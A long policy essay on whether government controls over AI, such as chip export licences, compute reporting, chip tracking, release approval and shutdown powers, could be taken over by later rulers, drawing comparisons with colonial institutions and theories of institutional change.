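# Could Controls on AI Be Taken Over by Later Rulers? The Evidence from Colonial Institutions and Recent AI Policy

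## The question, and the controls on AI it concerns

In October 2022 the United States began to require government licences for exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. President Joe Biden's officials designed the licences to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could get for frontier AI models (the most capable models of the day). When Donald Trump became president in January 2025, the licensing office and its legal powers remained in place. His officials shelved a worldwide licensing plan that Biden's officials had issued in their final days, and opened a path for some chip sales to China that Biden's officials had generally refused. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how in June 2026 Trump's officials also applied export controls to two models from an American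 company, Anthropic, which forced the models out of public access.

Governments are creating more powers of this kind over AI, and those who create them cannot choose who will hold them ten years later. The question is how that should affect today's decisions about which controls to build and how strong to make them.

### Controllers, successors and capture

A *control structure* is the set of laws, offices, records and technical devices that let someone permit, watch or stop an activity. For AI chips, it includes the export statutes, the licensing staff of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), their files on past applicants, and the performance thresholds that determine which chips need a licence. The *controller* is the person, party, government or company that can give orders through an institution at a given time. The controller need not be the office named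 on the rules. When BIS (2026) announced a new chip rule in November 2026, it credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule.

A *handover* happens when an institution passes from one controller to the next, through independence, election, coup or sale. The *successor* is the new controller, whose aims the institution's builders did not choose. *Successor capture* happens when a successor takes over a control structure and uses it for purposes its builders did not intend.

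In the study of regulation, "capture" usually means *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation and get agencies to run it for their benefit, because the state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its founding in 1938. Regulatory capture needs no change of government, and the pressure comes from the companies. In successor capture, the pressure comes from whoever now gives the agency its orders, and the companies may well be the victims. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn of both dangers for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, saying that companies might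 try to capture their regulators and that officials might find new openings for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour. The two dangers need different remedies, because limits on lobbying, or on officials taking jobs in the industry, do very little to stop a new president from misusing the agency.

A controller can also change how its own creation is used. *Repurposing* means putting existing rules or powers to a new use without replacing them, whoever does it. Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether app in 2020 to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19, and in January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain its data for criminal investigations. The same party governed throughout, so this was repurposing without a successor. The distinction matters because a builder who can be trusted to keep a promise gives the public some protection against repurposing, but only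 while the builder is in office.

Political scientists have a more exact vocabulary for how institutions change without collapsing. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), distinguish four kinds:

- *Displacement* removes old rules and brings in new ones. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in June 2026 signed a different one, Executive Order 14409, which on the reading of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* continues a shift in focus from AI safety to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.
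- *Layering* adds new rules on top of old ones. In November 2026 BIS added controls on the remote use of advanced chips to its existing controls on shipping them.
- *Drift* leaves the rules alone while the world moves around them. A reporting threshold fixed at a certain amount of computing catches fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for as developers learn to get the same abilities from less.
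- *Conversion* also leaves the rules in place, but the people who apply them turn them to a new purpose. Thelen's best-known case is a German law of 1897 that gave craft chambers authority over apprenticeships. Conservatives meant it to prop up small artisans against the labour movement. Decades later it supported an industrial training system that the unions helped to run.

This report concerns conversion. A successor can convert an institution without passing a new law, so the change would not appear in the statutes. The German case also shows that conversion can turn out well, and that the builders' intentions are not always the ones worth supporting.

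Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where the rules leave a lot of leeway to the people who apply them and where opponents have few ways to block a change. Without that leeway, anyone who wants a different result has to openly replace the rules or add to them. The things to look for in any control on AI are therefore how much discretion it leaves to its holder and who can stop the holder from using it. Stopping the holder calls for an *outside enforcer*, a body that the holder does not appoint or pay at will and that has the power and the motive to enforce a limit.

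### Why computing power is easy to govern

Several of the main controls on AI act on *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. It is attractive mostly because data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control. They are intangible, so people can copy them quickly while the original owner keeps them, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the long report behind Heim and colleagues' summary, identifies four properties that make compute governable.

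Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw large amounts of power, and nobody can buy or run those unnoticed. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, in operations per second or in the speed of the links between chips, so a rule can set a numerical threshold that an inspector can check. Its supply is also concentrated. A handful of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design and the machines that print the finest circuits, and some steps have only one company. A government that can give orders to those companies can restrict sales to nearly every customer in the world.

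Regulating AI through compute has limits. As chips and algorithms improve, any given ability takes less compute. Models that once needed a conspicuous data centre no longer do, so only the newest and largest stay visible to regulators. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can and took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4.

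The four properties hold whatever the regulator's aims. A register of large data centres could help an official find political opponents just as easily as reckless developers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this, calling compute governance "a double-edged sword" and warning that it can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Several of the longer report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate it, and the summary invites readers to be suspicious for that reason. Their affiliation gives more cause to doubt the policy advice than the four properties, which anyone can check against the chip market.

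### How each control works

**Export licences for chips.** A company that wants to ship a listed chip to a listed country must first apply to BIS, which may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The lists are based on measured performance. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming refusal for some chips bound for China and Macau and began reviewing applications case by case. These chips, which include Nvidia's H200, have a "total processing performance" (a standard score of computing speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS calls the new policy discretionary, and could adopt it without Congress amending the statute.

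Licensing now also depends on who will use the chips, as well as where they are shipped. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter anywhere in the world needs a licence for covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. That threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small facility by current standards. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the sale can also fall under the requirement. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

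All this took effect on the day of publication, before the public comment period. BIS can act even faster through an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence, without public rulemaking. Chip export licences therefore exist as of December 2026. Morrison Foerster sees an uneven but clear long-term trend of expansion since 2022, and it has continued under presidents of both parties. Whoever holds this power can decide which countries and companies get compute in bulk, and on what terms.

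**Reporting of training runs and identity checks on cloud customers.** These controls give whoever holds them information, but not the power to refuse permission. Under a reporting rule, a developer must tell the government when it trains a model using more than a set number of computing operations. Biden's 2023 order set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), but the federal duty lapsed when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

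Under identity checks like those at a bank, a cloud company has to establish who is renting large amounts of its compute. Data centre operators can learn a good deal about what a customer is doing without opening its files. Heim and colleagues note that operators already see how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. A model serving the public needs constant traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored on site, so operators can get some indication from the traffic alone of which is under way. A general duty on American cloud companies to check identities is still a proposal, although the November 2026 chip rule gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out where their customers are based. A successor would inherit from either control records of who builds large models, where, and with whose machines.

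An *on-chip mechanism* is a feature built into an AI chip that reports on or restricts how the chip is used. Smuggling has prompted the push for these mechanisms. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the simplest version, a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay in the response sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

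A bill called the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This could be inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. The Commerce Department would choose the method, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a reading of the committee's text by a blogger without legal training. That would give whoever runs the department considerable discretion.

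Other designs go much further. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that limit how many others they can connect to, chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and a digital "start switch", similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, that several parties would have to turn together before a risky training run. These remain research ideas. The tracking mandate was still a proposal in November 2026, when Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. If it passes, a later government will inherit the hardware as well as the law. Repealing the law would not remove features built into chips, which stay there wherever the chips go and for as long as they last.

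**Approval of model releases.** Under this control, a developer needs an official's agreement before it offers a finished model to the public. American law has no such requirement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal forum Just Security argued in June 2026 that the order could hardly have done so, because a permit system would need a basis in an existing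 statute or a new one.

Practice has gone further than the text. Later that month, OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It released the model broadly in July, after what the news site Axios described as a green light from the administration. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this *de facto licensing*, meaning that developers need official approval though no law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reaches the same conclusion. The White House disputes this. One of its officials told CNBC, for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not approve releases by private companies.

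In December 2026, release approval therefore exists as a contested practice. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By Mahoney and Thelen's test, this is about as much discretion as a control can leave, because outsiders cannot compare a decision with the rule behind it.

A **shutdown order** would make a company stop running a model that is already in use. It requires a technical means of stopping the model wherever it runs and an official with the authority to issue the order. In the United States, a dedicated shutdown power has only been proposed. A bill to give one to the Department of Homeland Security was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

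### Why colonial institutions are a useful comparison

The oldest of these controls is about four years old and has been through one change of president, which gives us very little to learn from. The end of colonial rule provides a much longer record. At independence the departing power usually handed over a working state: police forces and their files, courts and prisons, tax and customs offices, land registers, and a body of law that let a governor license newspapers, ban meetings or detain people without trial. Most of these laws stayed in force until somebody repealed them. Imperial officials had created the institutions and laws for imperial purposes, and some of the ministers who took them over had been jailed under the same ordinances.

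The comparison is useful because dozens of colonies went through a handover in the three decades after 1945, many with nearly the same laws, and their later histories differ widely enough to ask what made the difference. Some new governments used the inherited powers against their opponents within a few years, while others used them sparingly or accepted limits on them. The comparison is inexact, since an American election changes the president but leaves Congress, the courts and the constitution in place, whereas independence often changed all of these at once. On the other hand, a colonial police state needed thousands of people to carry out its orders, any of whom might refuse, while a control that works through chips or software needs far fewer.

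People who accept that successors are a problem disagree about what to do. Some think governments should not build strong controls on AI, because a successor will eventually use them for ends the builders would reject. Others think governments should build the controls, along with limits that bind whoever inherits them. A third group thinks weak controls are the greater danger, because they leave the harms of AI unchecked and do little to stop a determined ruler from assembling stronger powers.

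## The case against building strong controls

People in the first group give little weight to the intentions of whoever proposes a control, because those people will leave office and the power will stay. In its strongest form, their argument goes like this:

1. A power strong enough to stop dangerous AI is strong enough to stop the controller's rivals and critics.
2. The power will outlast the people who build it.
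3. Over enough handovers, some successor will misuse it.
4. That successor can remove any limits the builders wrote.
5. Governments should therefore not build the power, or should build far less of it.

People can accept this argument and still think AI is dangerous. Someone who believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction may also think that whoever ran a worldwide regime over compute could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. Such a future could contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction. For that person, strict controls trade one catastrophic risk for another, and the trade looks worse while many democracies are weakening. Most of the argument's public defenders in 2026 work at American free-market think tanks and write more about stifled innovation, favouritism and censorship than about extinction.

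### A power that reaches everyone

Most controls on AI act on things that dangerous and harmless projects have in common. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch enrichment plants and reactors and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose. The same chips can train a model that designs pathogens or run one that edits a newspaper, and nobody has found a technical way to identify only the very risky jobs while keeping everyone else's computing private.

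In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard made an early version of this case in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argued that limits on compute would fail because volunteers could pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers, so a government serious about enforcement would end up monitoring everyone's machines. Volunteers have not trained frontier models this way, since training them still takes large data centres, but the worry grows as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

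The power to approve model releases gives whoever holds it more direct leverage over developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that when only the government stands between an AI company and its revenue, an administration can extract concessions, and later concessions may have nothing to do with safety. Kristian Stout, an innovation-policy specialist at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), has a similar concern about the voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout says officials could use a process meant to keep models from adversaries to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance that goes beyond the statutes.

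American broadcasting offers a precedent. Since 1934 the Federal Communications Commission has licensed stations to serve "the public interest", a phrase Congress left vague. Adam Thierer reports in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, has threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Thierer does not describe any revocations, but stations have reason to take the threats seriously because they cannot operate without a licence.

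This reasoning applies to some controls more than others. Reporting duties do not stop anyone from doing anything, and chip export licences mostly affect foreign buyers. Release approval and shutdown orders affect what people at home can read and write with AI, so it is hard to dispute that the same powers can silence critics.

### Why the power outlasts its builders

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. A feudal lord's followers were loyal to him personally, but modern officials earn a salary, work from written rules and files, and obey whoever holds the office above them. Weber concluded that a bureaucracy will readily work for anyone who gains control of it. Even an invading army needs to replace only the top officials, because everyone, including the invader, wants the administration to keep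 running. One of his examples was Otto von Bismarck, who spent his years as German chancellor filling the ministries with men who depended on him. When Bismarck fell from power in 1890, he was surprised to see them carry on as if nothing much had changed.

Alexis de Tocqueville found the same thing in France. The French kings had governed the provinces through *intendants*, appointed officials who answered to the royal council. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Tocqueville used administrative archives to show that the monarchy had largely built the centralised state that many of his contemporaries credited to the Revolution or to Napoleon. Each later upheaval removed the people at the top of the administration but left the rest of it working, with many of the same officials doing the same jobs for new rulers.

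French history complicates the argument against building such powers. The revolutionaries abolished the intendants, and for a time local voters elected their own administrators. But in 1800, about ten years after the abolition, Napoleon appointed prefects to do much the same work.

Not all control structures last. In an R Street Institute essay, Thierer recalls that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter brought in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s, decided that the airlines' hold on the board was so strong that it had to be abolished. Congress agreed, and the board closed after more than forty years. Stout's own historical warning, the Clipper Chip, was a 1993 plan to put encryption chips in telephones while government agencies held spare keys. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years. Biden's reporting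 requirement for large training runs ended on the first day of the next presidency.

Whether a control lasts probably depends mostly on who benefits from it. Howard compares bad AI rules to leaded petrol, which took decades to get rid of because some companies made so much money from it. The aviation board closed because a president and a Congress were willing to give up a power, and a successor who wants to use a power has no reason to do that. Laws without an expiry date also tend to stay on the books, as the legal publication Lawfare notes. So the second premise is false as a general law, but it is a fair guide to the powers that an abuser would find useful.

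### How often would successors misuse it?

If each of *n* successors independently has the same chance *p* of misusing a power, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The American presidency changed hands five times between 2001 and 2025, so *n* = 5 corresponds to roughly a quarter of a century.

| Chance that any one successor misuses the power | Chance of misuse within 5 handovers | Chance of misuse within 10 handovers |
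|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

With enough handovers, the result approaches certainty for any *p* above zero. The third premise is therefore true but not very informative, since the same holds for every power a government has. The decision requires comparing the expected harm from misuse with the harm the control would prevent.

Suppose that *p* is 10% and that misuse would be a fifth as bad as the AI catastrophe the control is meant to prevent. Over five handovers, the chance of misuse is about 41%, so the expected harm is about 8% of a catastrophe (0.41 × 0.2). Ignoring other drawbacks, the control is then worth building if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points over the same period. If misuse would be as bad as the catastrophe itself, the control would have to lower that chance by more than 41 points, which few people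 would expect a licensing office to achieve.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an easy mistake in the argument. Small abuses of power are common and permanent dictatorship is rare, so combining the frequency of small abuses with the severity of dictatorship overstates the expected harm from either.

None of the opponents discussed here estimates *p*. They cite cases chosen because something went wrong, and some are debatable examples of misuse. Thierer, for instance, objects that Trump's officials used the government's special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. But the same administration had negotiated the stake, so no successor was involved, and many voters would call the result a success. To estimate *p*, we would need to count all the governments that inherited a power, including those that left it alone. The former colonies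 come closest to providing that count.

Howard does give a reason to expect a higher rate for stronger powers. He argues that people who crave power will try to get jobs at the companies that hold the best models and in the government departments that make decisions about them. If so, *p* depends on how much power the office holds, and a licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world will attract worse candidates than a board that inspects lifts.

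Partisans also tend to misjudge the rate because they imagine their own side in charge. Shakeel Hashim writes in *Government control of AI has begun* that Trump's supporters may be happy with broad executive discretion over AI now but certainly will not be if Democrats win in 2028.

### Can a successor remove the limits?

Stout's main worry about the June order is that it is "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". The order rules out mandatory licensing, but another president could revoke that sentence with a signature. Officials got much the same effect without revoking it, by using an older statute to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, says these controls surprised the industry and produced "a licensing system in disguise". This happened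 under the president who had signed the order, so it was repurposing, but a successor could do the same.

Other limits have proved much harder to remove. The framers of the American constitution feared standing armies for roughly the reasons that opponents of AI controls now give, and they barred Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. That clause has been in force since 1789. Congress routinely renews the money, so the clause may restrain less than the framers hoped, but no president has been able to remove it. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Whether limits usually survive is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether they have an outside enforcer.

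Londoño seems to agree, because he proposes a law as the remedy. He thinks a pre-approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's would be a bad way to govern AI but still better than the current arrangement, since officials would have to publish their reasons, hear appeals and stay within what Congress authorised. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, October 2026) calls limits on the government's power to punish AI companies as urgent as limits on the companies. Asking for such limits makes sense only if some of them will hold. Londoño shares the first group's fears but ends up close to the second group, which would build controls and bind whoever inherits them.

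The fourth premise, that successors can remove any limit, also weakens the conclusion. A decision not to create a power is itself a limit, which successors could remove by creating the power themselves. The decision therefore protects people only to the extent that creating the power takes time and attracts attention. Building tracking hardware into millions of chips could take years, but requiring approval for model releases took almost no time because the export statutes already existed.

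### What the opponents would do instead

The opponents object to different things, so they propose different alternatives. Thierer mainly opposes government ownership, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. He and Nicholas Thielman extended the case in September in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The bill they oppose would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

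Stout is much friendlier to the government's current role. ICLE quotes him praising the June order for keeping review voluntary, and he wants policy to focus on the points where misuse happens and to spread defensive tools widely. Londoño has also welcomed voluntary arrangements. The White House and leading companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it in many ways a positive step that left questions open. By November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) was hoping for a light-touch statute, which he thought the threat of a presidential veto made more likely.

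Howard would regulate uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Companies would be liable for harm they cause with AI, and would have to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and would support open-source models so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. AI has advanced far faster than that forecast suggested, which weakens his case for waiting but not his point about who would want to sit on a licensing board.

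People who oppose strong controls out of fear for humanity's future often accept more regulation than the think tanks do. They can support some export controls and identity checks for cloud customers but reject control over the world's whole supply of compute, because they expect stricter controls to carry a greater danger of abuse.

### Courts, tax offices and armies

Every premise of the argument also applies to armies. Soldiers who can repel an invasion can overthrow a government, armies outlast the ministers who raise them, and coups are fairly common. Much the same is true of courts that can jail fraudsters and tax offices that can audit anyone. Costa Rica did apply this reasoning to its army, which it abolished in 1948 after a civil war, and it has stayed a democracy. But armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua in the same month as the abolition, and Costa Rica had to call on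 a regional defence treaty. Most countries keep an army because they think going without one would be worse.

Opponents of AI controls therefore need to show that AI differs from these cases. They can point out that a few technicians could operate some AI controls, whereas a coup needs thousands of willing soldiers. Courts and armies have also had centuries to acquire limits, while an AI licensing office would start with only the limits its founders wrote down.

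Opponents of strong controls also need their alternatives to prevent most of the serious harm, and this part of their case is weaker. Liability punishes a company after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Voluntary testing depends on developers who would each rather not be the only one to delay a release. If these measures would still prevent most of the serious harm, there is little reason to risk building a strong control that later rulers could take over. If they would not, that risk is still a reason to oppose a single office with power over all compute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a reporting rule or an export licence that a court can review.

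## The case for building controls with limits on whoever inherits them

Many people who worry about successors would still build strong controls on AI. They think a successor could not remove every limit, and that the harm a bad successor can do depends largely on how the builders designed the controls.

Suppose two countries each have an office that can stop the release of a dangerous AI model. The first office can act for any reason, in secret, for as long as it likes. The second can act only against a short list of dangers and must publish its reasons, and its bans end after a few weeks unless a court upholds them. Both offices could stop a model that helps people build biological weapons. But a president who wanted to punish a company for its politics could use the first office freely, and would have to persuade a judge to keep the second office's ban in place.

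The advice is to design each power as if a successor you distrust will hold it. In 1741 David Hume recorded a version of this as a maxim of political writers, that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He thought the maxim was a sound rule for constitutions even though it was false as a description of people.

### Keeping the power narrow

Sastry and colleagues discuss the dangers of compute governance at some length. Besides the political ones, they point out that hackers could attack a remote off switch, and that a central record of who uses compute would attract thieves and spies. They propose five guardrails.

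The simplest limit, leaving small-scale computing out of the rules, is probably also the most useful against a hostile successor. By one estimate, chips for AI data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. In early 2024, renting enough compute to reach the threshold in Biden's order would have cost at least $100 million. A register of customers that large would contain companies and almost no individuals, so a successor who wanted to find dissidents would have to build another one. This protection may not last if developers learn to pool gaming cards, as Howard warned.

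The guardrail on privacy similarly reduces what there is to inherit. Future hardware might let an inspector learn only whether a computation followed the rules, so a successor would have no other records of it to search.

Sastry and colleagues would also reserve advance controls for harms so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. They want regulators to review thresholds and lists at least once a year. Regulators could use these reviews to retire controls that no longer serve a purpose, but a successor could use them to lower the thresholds and cover more people.

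The last proposed guardrail is a set of safeguards, written into statute where possible. Congress could specify which kinds of control regulators may use, what information they may demand, and from whom. It could also require public comment on new rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general (watchdogs inside the agency), public reports and review by the courts. Some of these safeguards would survive a hostile president much better than others. A president can't dismiss federal judges, but Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general within a week of returning to office in 2025.

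### A power to block models, with conditions

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favoured laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as it treats airliners, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a power to "block or deter" the release of models that fail. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

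The essay leaves that protection vague, but a framework that Anthropic (2026) released with it describes some options. The agency could have to sue a developer instead of imposing penalties itself. In an emergency it might get a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. It could also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk and instead need one of four listed violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-tracked court case. Legislators could combine these safeguards as they liked, so a weak version of the power would also fit the framework.

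Amodei also worries about governments that have their own powerful AI. He suggests that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. He thinks AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposed duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the accusation, though compliance would be a heavier burden for a company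 just above the thresholds than for Anthropic. Some critics have also accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic replied in July that it had never advocated such a ban.

The company had a different reason to want limits on the government. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a "supply chain risk", and the letter imposing export controls on its models arrived two days after the essay appeared. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Amodei had just called for a blocking power, but presumably did not mean one exercised through a letter that stated no standard. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set the standards and the process.

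The Center for American Progress would also let the executive restrict a model, but only temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It argues for disclosure because officials could now secretly designate the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" entitled to early access to a new model before an election.

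The think tank would apply these limits "regardless of the authority used". This matters because officials who find one power tightly limited may turn to another with fewer conditions, as they did when they used export law on Anthropic's models. The congressional override looks weaker because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law. The president can veto that law, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. If restrictions instead expired unless Congress renewed them, the president would need Congress's support to keep them.

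### Auditing companies instead of approving models

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, would avoid having officials decide on each model. In the essay that FAI published in June 2026, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. Without a standard, he expected officials to keep refusing releases.

Several American states already require the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks. Ball wants private auditors, licensed by the government, to check whether each company follows its framework and to examine how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it, for example by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits or by buying only from them. He prefers private auditors because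 they could pay experts more than the civil service does, change their methods faster, and perhaps win the confidence of foreign governments that distrust Washington.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had already argued for regulating companies instead of models. By 2026 Ball had several reasons for this approach. Developers produce many models, and thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. Some risks also come from models that a company uses only internally. In future a model might change every day or differ for each user, leaving no fixed object to approve. The approach also makes some kinds of abuse harder, since an official who does not approve releases cannot hold one back to extract a favour.

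Ball accepts as fair the criticism that companies would be judged by rules they wrote themselves. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that auditors working inside them would learn enough to write better ones. Critics can reasonably discount this answer a little, because Ball was about to join OpenAI, which he disclosed. A draft bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes somewhat further by having licensed organisations assess whether a company's framework is adequate. But auditors must be able to measure the danger whichever standard they apply, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

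Under Ball's plan, a successor could also capture the office that licenses the auditors. In an earlier version, quoted in *Liability for misuse of models*, Ball wanted that office's powers to be "both significant and narrow", with no broad authority to make rules. The office could still revoke an auditor's licence for negligence, which would end the legal protection of every company the auditor covered. A hostile official could threaten to do this to make auditors fail a disfavoured company. Carrying out the threat would hurt many companies at once, so it would be harder to hide than a refusal to approve one model.

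### Why would a government bind itself?

All these proposals need someone in power to accept limits on that power. Political scientists have a fairly good explanation of when this happens. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that elected officials and their allies know they may lose the next election, and that their opponents will then control the agencies they have built. They therefore restrict those agencies in advance by writing detailed instructions into the statute, setting deadlines, giving outsiders the right to sue, and leaving decisions to professionals or independent commissions. These restrictions bind the officials who create them too, but they accept this in order to bind their opponents.

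Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument about courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). He argued that a party that expects to lose power wants a strong court as insurance, to protect it in opposition. South Korea's parties negotiated a new constitution in 1987, before a presidential election that several candidates had a real chance of winning. They created a powerful constitutional court, which has since removed two presidents from office. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition and expected to keep winning, the court gained power much more slowly.

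Suppose, for example, that an unlimited power is worth 1 to its builder when the builder's side holds office and −1 when the other side does. A limited power is worth 0.2 whichever side holds office, because it does some good and neither side can abuse it. If *p* is the chance that the builder's side will hold office, the unlimited power has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The builder prefers limits when 2*p* − 1 < 0.2, or when *p* is below 0.6.

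This assumes the limits hold. Suppose instead that they have an even chance of holding against the other side. The limited power is still worth 0.2 when the builder's side is in office, but when the other side is in office it averages −0.4, halfway between 0.2 and −1.

| Chance of holding office | Unlimited power | Limits certain to hold | Limits with an even chance of holding | No power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
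| 30% | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |

If the limits are reliable, building a limited power is better than building none at every value of *p*. If they hold only half the time, it is never the best choice, because a builder who expects to lose would do better to build nothing and one who expects to win would do better with no limits. On these numbers, no builder should choose limits unless they have more than a two-thirds chance of holding. The values are invented, but the case for limited powers depends heavily on how often limits have survived a change of ruler.

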